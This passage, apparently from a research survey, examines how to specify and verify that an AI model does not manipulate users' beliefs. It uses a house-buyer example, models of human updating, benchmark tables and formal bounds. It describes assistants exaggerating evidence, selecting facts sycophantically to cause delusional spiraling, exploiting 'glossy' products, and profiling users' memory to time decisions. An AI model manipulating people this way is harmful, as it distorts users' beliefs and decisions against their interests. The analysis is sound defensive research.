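*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that the reported belief didn't change at all in 67.3% of them. Beliefs moved 0.49 points for each point of Bayesian change across the whole dataset, but 0.95 points when only the trials in which the belief moved were counted. The overall average therefore doesn't mean that people gave evidence a constant weight of about one half. Reports were more likely to change when the assistant's result was further from what the participant expected.

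Counting only the trials in which people changed their estimates is bound to make them look more responsive, so the higher figure doesn't show that they update perfectly whenever they update. People can also change their belief without changing the estimate they report. In the benchmark that Biswas and colleagues use, a participant might start with an estimate of 60% that counts as much as ten past observations. One correct answer should then raise it to 7/11, or about 64%. Someone who thinks in multiples of ten would still report 60%.

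Whatever the cause, a uniform weight of one half describes these reports poorly. They are closer to the model that Bruckner and colleagues fitted to the helicopter task, in which a person keeps her old belief as long as it predicts the new data about as well as the alternative. This matters for specifying manipulation because an average can describe almost nobody. If half the house buyers stayed at 50% after hearing about the rust and the other half went to 80%, the average would be 65%, a belief that none of them held.

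### From choice displays to persuasive conversations

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths tested whether a model can forecast the effect of deliberate influence, in this case through choice displays, in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023). None of the studies above did this. Participants chose between options whose features were hidden, and uncovering each piece of information had a cost. Their resource-rational model calculates which pieces a person should uncover and when to stop. A default option, a suggested alternative or a highlighted feature changes the best way to search, and therefore what the person is likely to choose.

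The model accounted for how people responded to all three kinds of nudge. Callaway and colleagues then used it to design new nudges automatically, and these improved people's decisions more than nudges based on simpler rules of thumb. Of all the models, this one comes closest to the predictor role. It could calculate which piece of information to highlight for a particular choice, whereas a catalog could only have listed defaults and highlighting as influential.

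Researchers studying a persuasive conversation know much less than Callaway and colleagues, who set the cost of looking and knew every payoff. Nobody knows how much effort it takes a house buyer to think through a paragraph about rust. Participants in the experiment also revealed their search by uncovering information one piece at a time, but researchers can't see a reader's train of thought. The experiment measured choices, so it doesn't show that the model can forecast a belief. Studies of updating do measure beliefs, but mostly after people see a drawn ball, a one-line verdict or a record of right and wrong answers.

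An experiment could narrow this gap by fixing the evidence while leaving the conversation free. Participants could discuss with a language model whether an unfamiliar machine will fail. Beforehand, they would study records showing how often failing and sound machines produce each test result, so that the researchers knew every likelihood ratio. The language model could word its messages freely but could report only results from a fixed list, with a combined likelihood ratio of 16. The researchers would randomly vary whether it reported them in one message or eight, whether it opened with a vivid story, and how much time people had. Each participant would start near 50% and estimate the probability of failure once, at the end.

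With the parameter values from earlier examples, the models make these predictions:

| Model | One message | Eight messages |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | 94% | 94% |
| Exact Bayes with cautious reporting (d = 0.08) | 87% | 87% |
| Constant evidence weight of 0.47 | 79% | 79% |
| Fixed budget for each message | 70% | 94% |
| Imprecise sense of evidence strength | 85% | 98% |

Of the models in the table, only those with a fixed budget or an imprecise sense of evidence strength predict that splitting the evidence into parts changes people's judgments, and only those with the imprecise sense predict that people will overshoot the Bayesian answer. Search models predict that the opening story affects judgments when people search briefly, and that this effect fades when they have more time. If the effect is the same however long people think, a catalog entry recording its average size would forecast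 judgments as well as a search model.

The researchers should estimate each model's parameters before the conversations, for example by giving the same people the task with bags of chips. This would also show whether the weight a person gives to evidence in one task carries over to another. They should then publish the forecasts before the conversations start, because a flexible model can fit almost any result afterwards.

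The main comparison would need 45 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 13-point difference expected from imprecision. This assumes that final beliefs vary about as much as the belief changes that Shen and colleagues measured, which had a standard deviation of 22 points. Detecting a 5-point shift caused by a story would take about 300 people in each group.

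## Which benchmark separates manipulation from fair influence

Approximate-Bayesian models complicate choosing a benchmark for fair influence, because they explain many errors as the best use of a limited mind. Suppose an assistant starts with a figure of $1,000 for a repair bill, and the house buyer adjusts down from it but stops while her estimate is still too high. If further thought wasn't worth her time, a developer could argue that she made no mistake for the assistant to exploit.

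### Exploiting a reasonable error

Philosophers disagree about whether limited minds should meet a different standard of rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists Gigerenzer among those who change the standard to suit human limits, and Kahneman and Tversky among those who keep it and say people fall short of it. David Thorstad sides with Gigerenzer. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his book *Inquiry Under Bounds*, he holds that judgments of epistemic rationality should take into account limited ability and the cost of thinking, and should assess how people inquire instead of what they end up believing.

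Levy wants to keep Bayes' rule as the standard for belief but can accept a more lenient standard for everyday life. Bayes' rule would still be the right standard for work such as science.

We can write a rule against manipulation without settling this dispute, because both sides are judging the person being influenced rather than whoever influences her. Even if the buyer is entirely reasonable to stop adjusting when she does, that doesn't excuse an assistant that chose $1,000 because she would stop there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with a crowded subway car. A passenger can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, although an assistant has to mention some number first, it can avoid choosing one for its effect.

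Nguyen argues in *Hostile Epistemology* that some vulnerabilities are unavoidable for any finite mind. People have to take shortcuts because there is too much to investigate, so the people who get exploited are often neither careless nor defective. Nguyen's own shortcut is to avoid alcohol with beautiful labels, since companies that are good at design often neglect the drink. If enough buyers did this, those companies would switch to plain labels. A more worrying example is the feeling of having understood something, which people use as a signal to stop thinking. A conspiracy theory that produces this feeling can lead people to stop investigating before they find its flaws.

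Nguyen adds that the exploitation doesn't have to be intentional. Junk food makers may have found their recipes by trying many and keeping what sold. Training an assistant on users' approval could produce exploitative messages in the same way, so the developer can't use the listener's good sense as a defense either.

Accounts of manipulation that refer to reason only partly settle what counts as exploitation. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning, the $1,000 question isn't manipulation, because adjusting from a starting figure is how the buyer reasons about the bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes newer accounts that fit this case better. Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators use a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it, so that she fails to respond properly to her reasons. Jason Hanna requires that the influence change her deliberation "for the worse", and Robert Noggle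 defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake.

"Worse" and "mistake" both need a standard of comparison. The buyer's estimate is a mistake by the standard of Bayes' rule, but it may not be one by the standard of the best procedure for a mind like hers. A third standard is the estimate she would have made with the same effort if the assistant had not picked the number. This standard includes the error that the assistant added, without treating her decision to stop early as a fault.

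### Three benchmarks on one report

A checker could therefore compare the buyer's belief with any of three benchmarks. The ideal posterior is the belief Bayes' rule gives for the evidence. The same-budget benchmark is what she would believe after the same amount of thought about a neutral presentation. The reflective benchmark is what she would believe if she thought longer about the message she received.

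Suppose she starts at 50%, the rust has its usual likelihood ratio of 4, and her evidence weight is 0.47. A plain, honest report takes her to 66%. If the assistant instead claims that 95% of failing boilers have such rust and only 5% of lasting ones do, the claimed ratio is 19, and she ends at 80%. If the assistant reports the true figures and explains them clearly, perhaps by counting boilers instead of quoting percentages, and this raises her evidence weight to 0.8, she ends at 75%.

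The table shows the benchmark for each message and whether her belief is within 5 points of it. The reflective benchmark assumes that she thinks long enough to use the evidence fully.

| Message | Her belief | Ideal posterior | Same-budget benchmark | Reflective benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 66% | 80%, fails | 66%, passes | 80%, fails |
| Exaggerated report | 80% | 80%, passes | 66%, fails | 95%, fails |
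| Clear explanation | 75% | 80%, passes | 66%, fails | 80%, passes |

The ideal posterior is the worst benchmark for a rule about honesty, because the plain report fails it and the lie passes. A developer who had to satisfy it would have a reason to exaggerate to everyone who underuses evidence. The exaggeration would also harm anyone whose evidence weight the developer misjudged. For example, a buyer who used evidence in full would fully believe the exaggerated figures and end at 95%.

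The same-budget benchmark flags the exaggeration and doesn't count the buyer's caution against the assistant. However, it also penalizes the clear explanation, which helped her. (With a tolerance of 10 points, the explanation would just pass.) A checker could avoid penalizing the explanation by defining the neutral presentation as the clearest one possible, but then the plain report would fail for being 9 points too low. That standard might be reasonable for a doctor who has to obtain informed consent, but it is too broad as a definition of manipulation, because a dull report isn't manipulative.

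The checker also has to use the sample budget a person would have had without the influence being tested. Under the Bayesian sampler, a buyer with a subjective probability of 80% and a β of 1 reports 75% on average if she draws ten samples, but only 65% if a countdown clock limits her to two. If the checker also assumed two samples, the benchmark would fall to 65% and the clock would count as fair influence. No published manipulation specification appears to use the Bayesian sampler as a benchmark, so nobody seems to have worked out such details.

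The reflective benchmark classes the exaggerated report as manipulation, but for a bad reason. The buyer is at 80%, and more thought about the false figures would take her to 95%, so the report counts as manipulation only because she hasn't fully absorbed the lie. If she had thought longer and reached 95%, the benchmark would class it as fair influence. Reflection can undo the effect of an anchor, but it strengthens the effect of a lie she has no reason to doubt. The benchmark must therefore also require the message to be true. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions include this requirement because they give the listener all the available relevant information as well as time.

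For true messages, a one-sided version of the reflective benchmark is more sensible. It would flag a message only if more thought would move the buyer back toward her starting belief. The plain report would pass, since more thought would move her further from that belief, from 66% to 80%. An alarmed report that took her to 95% would fail, because more thought would bring her back down.

A checker could also combine the benchmarks and accept any belief between 66%, which this buyer would reach from a neutral report, and 80%, which the evidence supports. The assistant may then help her use the evidence better but may not push her belief beyond what the evidence supports. All three messages in the table would pass, including the lie, so a separate rule on truthfulness would be needed to exclude it. The alarmed report would still fail. If the buyer tended to overreact to weak evidence, the lower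 limit would be the ideal posterior and the upper limit would be her belief after a neutral report.

### The right belief for the wrong reason

Even this range doesn't distinguish a clear explanation from a vivid story. Suppose the assistant gives the plain report and adds the story of the flooded cellar, which roughly doubles the odds the buyer puts on failure. She ends up putting the chance of failure at 80%, which is the Bayesian answer. Renzo would still call this manipulation, because on his account a manipulator can lead someone to do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

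The difference between the story and the explanation appears when the evidence changes. If she starts at 50%, her new belief follows

new log-odds = α × log L + s

where s is a push that doesn't depend on the evidence. The explanation raises α from 0.47 to 0.8. The story leaves α at 0.47 and adds an s of about 0.73. The next table shows where each would take her if the inspector's finding had been uninformative (a ratio of 1), or had favored the boiler lasting (a ratio of 1/4).

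| Likelihood ratio | Bayes' rule | Clear explanation | Plain report with the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 25% | 52% |

The explanation makes her more sensitive to the evidence. The story raises her estimate of the risk whatever the evidence is, and leaves her thinking that even a boiler with a good inspection will probably fail. The story fits Moti Gorin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

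An experimenter could estimate α and s by randomly assigning buyers to many boilers whose inspection results differ in strength and direction, then having an assistant discuss each boiler with its buyers. If every buyer starts at 50%, the slope in a regression of final log-odds on the log-likelihood ratio estimates α, and the intercept estimates s. A fair assistant would keep the slope between the value a neutral report produces and 1, and the intercept near zero.

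This test judges an assistant's behavior across many cases, so it suits a developer better than a user who wants to know about one conversation. It can also miss manipulation. An assistant could tell a frightening story whenever the evidence was bad and a comforting one whenever it was good, and this would increase the slope just as a clear explanation does. It could also exaggerate in both directions, turning a ratio of 4 into 19 and a ratio of 1/4 into 1/19. Buyers with an evidence weight of 0.47 would then end at 80% and 20%, the values Bayes' rule gives for the true ratios.

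Whether stories told in both directions are unfair is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even if they give people no new information. If smokers give too little weight to what they already know, a disturbing photograph may bring their beliefs closer to the evidence. The case against exaggeration is stronger, because a buyer who discovered the false figures would have good reason to distrust the assistant's next report, and anyone she had already given them to would start from false information.

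### True but selective evidence

An assistant can also mislead with a report that is accurate and plainly worded. Suppose the inspector found rust but also ran a pressure test, which the boiler passed. The test result has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, which cancels the rust finding, so the buyer should stay at 50%. If the assistant mentions only the rust, the buyer ends at 66%.

If the checker calculates the benchmarks from the message alone, none of them reveals the omission. The ideal posterior is 80%, so by that standard she underestimates the chance of failure. The same-budget benchmark is 66%, which matches her belief exactly, so the message passes. Thinking longer about the rust would move her further from 50%. If the checker uses everything the assistant knew, both the ideal posterior and the same-budget benchmark are 50%, and the message fails by 16 points. The benchmark therefore has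 to depend on what the assistant could have told her.

Selection can do more damage over a long conversation, especially when it responds to what the user thinks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who discusses a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, with a chatbot. In each round, she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one tries to support the opinion she just voiced. In the version most relevant here, the sycophantic chatbot must report only true facts. The user updates by Bayes' rule but assumes the chatbot is impartial.

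When she voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A chatbot that is always sycophantic does so 64% of the time, because it can pick a supporting fact unless both facts point to the truth. She treats each fact as having a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so once she has heard three more misleading facts than accurate ones, her belief in the truth has fallen to 23%. She then voices the false opinion so often that the next fact is more likely to be misleading than accurate.

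With these settings and unlimited rounds, she has about a 15% chance of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood at some point, compared with less than 1% for an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues ran conversations of 100 rounds and found that restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced such "delusional spiraling" but didn't eliminate it. The chatbot's only aim in this model is to agree with her, so a rule about intent to deceive wouldn't cover the problem.

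As with the prosecutor and the judge, the ideal posterior reveals the selection only if the checker calculates that posterior using the true selection process instead of the user's mistaken idea of it. Chandra and colleagues also modeled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and infers how sycophantic it is. Spiraling became rarer but didn't disappear. This user's belief is the ideal posterior by construction, so a rule based on that posterior would never flag the chatbot, whereas a comparison with the impartial chatbot would.

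It isn't obvious that a rule should flag that case. If this user starts at 50% and her expectations about chatbots are accurate, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the chatbots she might meet. Most of the danger comes from her not knowing how the chatbot selects facts, and a developer could reduce that danger by telling her. But Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people noticed sycophancy and accepted it as valid or even desirable, so disclosure may protect real users less than it protects a Bayesian.

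### Which presentation is neutral?

The impartial chatbot is a workable definition of a neutral presentation when there are two facts and room to report only one. With more facts, different definitions give different answers. Suppose an assistant has ten findings about the boiler, six with a likelihood ratio of 2 and four with a ratio of 1/2. Their combined ratio is 4, but the buyer will read only three. Her evidence weight is 0.47.

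| Presentation | Ratio she receives | Her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three findings for failure | 8 | 73% |
| Two for failure and one against | 2 | 58% |
| One sentence that sums up all ten | 4 | 66% |
| Three findings chosen at random | 1/8 to 8 | 27% to 73% |

The assistant that picks three findings for failure is cherry-picking. With a tolerance of 10 points, its message fails the test if the neutral presentation is two findings for failure and one against, but passes if the neutral presentation is the summary. Random selection doesn't deliberately favor either side, but a third of the time it gives her more findings against failure than for it. The summary seems the best of these, but she has to trust the assistant's arithmetic, and on a contested question people would disagree about how much weight to give each finding.

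Other choices have no obvious neutral option. An assistant has to present the findings in some order and send them in one message or several, and the number of messages may change how much of the evidence she uses.

Some alignment researchers have suggested a way to avoid specifying the neutral presentation directly. They accept that human reasoning is often inaccurate, but assume that it eventually converges on something accurate unless an AI system subjects it to destructive manipulation, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Let n be the number of actions the system can take at each step, such as the words it can write next, and let S be the set of manipulative sequences of actions. A random writer produces a particular sequence x of length |x| with probability n^−|x|. The proposal requires

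Σ n^−|x| < ε, summed over all x in S

so a random writer has a probability below ε of producing anything manipulative. The AI system then assumes that the person will learn to act nearly optimally as long as it avoids the sequences in S. Fair influence, on this view, is whatever leaves that long-run process intact.

This is attractive because it requires only that people recover from ordinary errors, not that they already be Bayesian. But random text is a poor guide to ordinary influence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and an ε of 0.001, S could contain about 10⁴⁴ ten-word messages. Nearly all random sequences of words are gibberish, so every meaningful ten-word sentence in English could be manipulative without exceeding the limit. Measuring rarity against what people normally write would be more realistic, but flattery and scare stories are common there, and exceptionally clear explanations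 are rare.

A related idea is that manipulation takes a lot of optimization, so an algorithm with little computing power would seldom produce it. A developer could therefore take the baseline message from a model not trained on users' reactions. That baseline would be useful against systems that learn to exploit people, though it would inherit any slant in ordinary writing. One critic also doubted that people's beliefs under typical influence are close to accurate.

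Another model of human bias starts from the opposite assumption, that an AI system can get any answer from a person by choosing how to describe the options. The descriptions are logically equivalent, but one might be a paragraph and another a ten-volume encyclopedia. Under this assumption alone, it is meaningless to ask what the person really prefers. The model therefore adds examples of interactions that people agree are fair, honest and informative, and examples of bad ones, and the system has to generalize from them. This is probably closest to how a regulator would define neutrality in practice. People can easily agree on examples for boiler inspections, but agreement is much harder for abstract or political questions, where they also have more reason to worry about manipulation.

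### Judging by what happens to the person

More accurate beliefs can also lead a person to a worse decision. Suppose the buyer is choosing between two new boilers. She expects model A to last 10 years and model B to last 20, but A will last 5 and B will last 7. An assistant shows her extensive, accurate records for model B only. She correctly lowers her estimate for B to 7 years, leaves A at 10, and buys A. All her beliefs are at least as accurate as before, but her boiler will last 5 years instead of the 7 she would have got from B.

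Economists usually judge influence by its effect on welfare. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers products to a user who slowly learns how good they are. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are. In the detailed model, a good product never produces bad news, and a bad one eventually does, but not while it remains glossy. The user knows that glossy products exist and updates by Bayes' rule.

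Acemoglu and colleagues compare a platform's behavior before and after AI. Before AI, the platform knows no more than the user, so it offers the product she thinks most likely to be good until bad news arrives, and then moves on to the next. After AI, the platform can tell from other customers' data which products are glossy at the start. The user's only bias is that she doesn't realize this, so she learns nothing from what the platform chooses to offer.

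Suppose that half of all products are good and half of the bad ones are glossy. A good product is worth $1 to her and a bad one is worth nothing. In the model, the platform charges exactly what she expects a product to be worth, so she starts by paying 50 cents. If the platform offers a product it knows isn't glossy, the chance that the product is good is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds, so she pays 50 cents for something worth 67 cents on average. If it offers one it knows is glossy, she pays 50 cents for something worth nothing. Because no bad news arrives while the gloss lasts, she grows more confident over time, and the price can rise toward 67 cents.

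In both cases her belief differs from what the platform's information supports, by 17 points when the product isn't glossy and by 50 or more when it is. A strict rule about beliefs would flag both, but only the glossy product makes her worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the overall effect on users depends on how long gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the platform earns more by steering users toward better products, and its extra information helps users. If it lasts a long time, the platform earns more from glossy products, and users do worse than before AI. Under some further conditions, adding products then makes users even worse off, because the platform has a better chance of finding a glossy one.

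The harm depends on users not knowing what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users were fully rational, there would be an equilibrium in which they treat an offer of anything other than the product they rate highest as a sign of manipulation, so the platform could not use any of its information. This would protect users from glossy products, but they would also lose the platform's help when gloss is short-lived.

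Their benchmark is the user's welfare before AI, calculated with the true probabilities instead of her beliefs. This avoids defining a neutral presentation, and influence that makes her better off doesn't count as manipulation. However, it requires knowing what each product is worth to her. According to *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a Brookings Institution summary of the work, it is unclear how regulators could design rules without access to the platform's detailed information. For beliefs about vaccines or elections, there is often no agreed measure of welfare.

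Welfare also can't define manipulation, because people can manipulate someone for her own good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The friend may be right to do it, but an honest way would have been better. An assistant that frightened the house buyer into replacing a boiler that was about to fail would pass a welfare test, even if it had invented the flooded cellar.

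## What could be guaranteed about a system with each model

An assistant can pass every test its developer runs and still manipulate someone in a conversation the tests didn't cover. To guarantee anything beyond the test results, the developer has to argue from a model of how the assistant's messages affect people.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety guarantee needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. It also needs a verifier, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee is relative to the world model. For example, if the model assumed that readers ignore everything an assistant writes, it would be easy to prove that the assistant never manipulates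 anyone, but the proof would not apply to readers who are influenced by what it writes.

In a rule against manipulation, the human model is the part of the world model that turns a message into a belief. The specification compares that belief with a benchmark, and the verifier checks the comparison for every message the assistant might send. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, standardized tests are level 2, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, at which the tester knows how much of the space of possible cases remains unchecked. Experiments on how AI systems persuade people are level 1 or 2.

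Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest giving the world model a set of possible behaviors for each person and having the verifier check the specification against all of them. For the house buyer, the set might contain every evidence weight from 0 to 1. Her belief after the rust report could then be anywhere from 50% to 80%, and the message would pass only if every belief in that range were acceptable. A larger set makes the guarantee more reliable but lets fewer messages pass, and none would pass if the set contained every conceivable reaction.

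Later work hasn't filled the gap. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area but says they remain challenging to construct. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that the software around an AI agent can block forbidden actions whatever the agent tries to do, but the proof doesn't cover truthfulness or non-deception. Software can intercept an action such as deleting a file, but a misleading sentence reaches the user in the same way as an honest one.

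*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) offers a possible language for the human part of a world model. Its causal models don't assume that people form beliefs rationally, and they can represent how a person with limited resources forms memories. The framework so far covers only one decision maker at a time, and its examples concern saving and spending, so someone would still have to add an assistant and a theory of persuasion.

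Verification would be limited even with a perfect human model. According to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), no finite formal verifier can certify every acceptable case once cases become complex enough. This limit is less serious for messages, because a verifier that fails to approve some harmless ones could still avoid approving any harmful ones, and the assistant could replace a message that is too complex to certify with a simpler one.

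### A single value or a detector

If the buyer is modeled as an ideal Bayesian observer, the verifier mostly does arithmetic, because the buyer's prior and the likelihood ratio determine a single correct belief. If the assistant may report only findings from a list with known likelihood ratios, the verifier also avoids the general problem that Liu proved intractable.

The inputs are still uncertain. Suppose the checker's estimates of the buyer's prior odds and the rust's likelihood ratio could each be off by a factor of 1.5. The errors multiply, so the correct posterior odds could be anywhere from 1.8 to 9, which is a probability of 64% to 90% instead of a single value of 80%.

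Within that range, a developer can promise that the evidence in the message supports a belief between 64% and 90%. This is useful because an auditor can check it without knowing how the buyer thinks. But it doesn't guarantee what she will believe, since she may underuse the evidence or become frightened.

A catalog of heuristics gives the developer a detector with error rates. Suppose 2% of an assistant's messages contain a tactic on the list, and the detector catches 90% of those but flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 messages, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 490. Of the 9,330 that pass, 20 contain a listed tactic, or about one in 470.

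The developer can estimate such rates from test conversations. Moon and Varshney mention methods that compute confidence intervals for how often a language model fails in multi-turn conversations. If testers find no failures in 300 randomly chosen conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, as long as real conversations resemble the tested ones.

None of these figures limits how far a message can move a belief, since a message can persuade without using a listed tactic. A developer who relies on a catalog can promise that certain tactics will be rare, which a regulator may want for its own sake, but can't use this to promise anything about how beliefs will change.

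### A bound on how far evidence can move a belief

Resource-rational updating does provide a bound on effects. In the formula of Zhu and colleagues, each piece of evidence adds its log-likelihood ratio, multiplied by an evidence weight, to the person's log-odds. A sum can't be larger in size than the sizes of its terms added together. For n pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios L₁ to Lₙ, this gives

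|final log-odds − initial log-odds| ≤ α_max × (|log L₁| + … + |log Lₙ|)

where α_max is the largest evidence weight the person might use. In the theory, no weight is above 1. A buyer who starts at 50% and hears only about the rust must therefore end between 20% and 80%, however much or little she thinks about it. The checker doesn't have to know her budget, and the wording of the report makes no difference.

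The measured weights cannot tighten the bound, because they are averages across studies and do not limit any one person's weight. Weights from 0.33 to 0.47 would take the buyer to between 61% and 66%, but a developer who promised that no buyer would go above 66% would be wrong about everyone with a weight above 0.47.

The bound also loosens quickly when the evidence is mixed, because the formula adds up evidence on opposite sides instead of letting it cancel. Suppose the assistant reports ten findings about the boiler, six with a likelihood ratio of 2 and four with a ratio of 1/2. Together they support 80% confidence, but even with a maximum weight of 0.47, the formula allows the buyer to reach 96%.

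A more careful calculation separates the findings for failure from those against it. The highest possible belief in failure results when the findings for it get the largest weight and those against it get the smallest. The lowest results when the weights are reversed.

| Weights the checker allows | Lowest belief | Highest belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 for every finding | 66% | 66% |
| 0.33 to 0.47 | 52% | 74% |
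| 0 to 1 | 6% | 98% |

The last row is so wide that it hardly constrains the assistant, but it reflects a real possibility. If the assistant explains the six findings that point to failure clearly and puts the other four in a dense paragraph, the buyer might give the first group nearly full weight and the second group almost none.

In the experiments with bags of chips, the estimated weight on old beliefs, β, was also slightly below 1, according to slides from the Gershman Lab. To allow for this, the checker has to add (1 − β) × |old log-odds| to the bound for each message. If β is 0.90, this adds 0.22 for a buyer who is 90% sure and nothing for one who is 50% sure.

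Other errors in the theory are more serious. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes several rival rules for how a persuaded person updates, which are useful for testing the bound. In one, the person updates correctly but from a different prior than the modeler expects. The bound still holds, because it limits how far her log-odds move, not where they start. It also holds if her new belief lies partway between the old one and the Bayesian posterior.

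The bound fails if people overreact to evidence, which one rule in the same work allows. A buyer with an imprecise sense of the strength of evidence can reach 98% on eight hints that together support only 94%, which a maximum weight of 1 should rule out. The checker could raise the maximum to 2.4, the weight that such a buyer gives to very weak evidence. But the rust report could then take her from 50% to 97%, and with a bound that loose the checker would seldom flag anything.

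Tone is a worse problem. The formula leaves it out, so a verifier would conclude that the alarmed assistant can't move the buyer above 80% and would approve the kind of message the rule was meant to stop.

A checker can repair this by adding a term for pushes that don't depend on the evidence:

|final log-odds − initial log-odds| ≤ α_max × Σ|log Lᵢ| + Σ|sᵢ|

Suppose experiments showed that a vivid story never adds more than 0.73 to anyone's log-odds, which is about a doubling of the odds. With one such story and a maximum evidence weight of 1, the buyer's probability can't go above 89%. With five stories, the limit is 99%. The repaired bound is useful only if the checker can count the pushes in a message and measure how large they get, which a catalog with effect sizes was supposed to do.

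### Guarantees that depend on the number of answers

Answers in the Bayesian sampler vary at random, so a developer can only promise that something is probable. For the buyer with a subjective probability of 80%, ten samples and a β of 1, the standard deviation of a single answer is 0.105. Suppose the checker knows the benchmark exactly and wants a shift of 0.05 to be two standard errors away from it. The standard error of the average of n answers is 0.105/√n, so

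n = (2 × 0.105 / 0.05)² ≈ 18

Eighteen answers is a minimum. With that many, the checker will catch a true shift of 0.05 only about half the time if she flags anything more than two standard errors from the benchmark. To catch it 80% of the time, she needs 36 answers, or about 70 in each group if she has to estimate the benchmark from a comparison group whose answers are equally variable.

These numbers also hold only if the answers are independent, which is hard to arrange when one person gives them all. Castillo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people repeatedly reproduced the length of a sound, and their errors depended on both recent and much earlier errors. If every pair of the buyer's answers has a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of her average never falls below 3.3 points, no matter how often the checker asks, so a shift of 5 points would always be smaller than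 two standard errors.

Asking many people once each avoids this problem but adds the variation between them. If their belief changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, placing a 5-point shift two standard errors from the benchmark takes 78 people instead of 18. The result is also only an average, so an assistant that pushed half its users 15 points too high and the other half 15 points too low would show no shift.

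### Inferring a person's budget

A developer could narrow the range of possible beliefs by estimating how much computation a particular person uses. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presents a general way to estimate this from people's behavior. The method assumes that a person reasons by a procedure she can stop at any point, such as looking further and further ahead in a maze. A computer runs the procedure, records what it would choose after each step, and then finds which stopping points best explain the observed choices. A run to the largest number of steps also gives the choices for every smaller number, so testing them all takes no longer than testing the largest.

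The method was tested on three tasks. In the first, simulated players with known budgets moved through mazes, and the method recovered those budgets almost perfectly. The other two tasks used real people. In a game with 46,994 rounds, a speaker described one of three colors so that a listener could pick it out, and the budget was how many times each player reasoned about the other's interpretation. In chess, the budget was how many positions a player explored before moving. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the move or color. The rival models explain mistakes with random noise or, in chess, with how far players search beyond their habitual moves.

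| Task | Budget model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | 44% | 20% |
| Colors, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colors, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The budget model was far better at predicting the simulated players, whose behavior it had generated, but hardly better at predicting people. The inferred budgets still made sense. Stronger chess players and those with more time had larger budgets, and the weakest players of the color game seemed to describe colors literally, without considering how the listener would interpret the words. But Jacob and colleagues estimated the human budgets for groups, and a guarantee for one house buyer would require an estimate of her own budget.

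*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) presents a method for estimating an individual agent's limits while it acts. Each agent has to look at an object in one room of a maze and then walk to the matching exit, but at every step it may forget what it saw. Agents that often forget the object go back to check it, and agents with no memory don't look at all. The method keeps many guesses about how often an agent forgets, simulates what the agent would remember under each guess, and gives more weight to the guesses that predict its next action.

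After 100 steps, the average estimate of the forgetting rate was within 0.01 of the true value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave agents with good memories alone, give reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and give directions to the most forgetful ones.

All of these agents were simulated, and the method was given the maze and the form of the forgetting in advance. The experiment shows that the method can recover a limit when the model is right, but not that real people have limits of that form. Even under these conditions, different limits could produce similar behavior. For an agent with a forgetting rate of 0.4, the estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 before it settled.

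Estimating the house buyer's evidence weight would be much harder. When her belief is near 66%, a difference of 0.1 in her weight changes her belief after the rust report by only about 3 points. If her answers have a standard deviation of 10.5 points, the checker needs around 45 independent answers to estimate the weight to within 0.1, which is more than most buyers would be willing to give.

Giving such estimates to the assistant also creates a risk. If the assistant has an estimate that a user forgets caveats within a few minutes, it can remind her of them, but it can also mention them early and ask for a decision after she has forgotten them. For a guarantee, it is safer to check a wide range of budgets than to let the assistant profile each user.

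### Optimizing against a wrong human model

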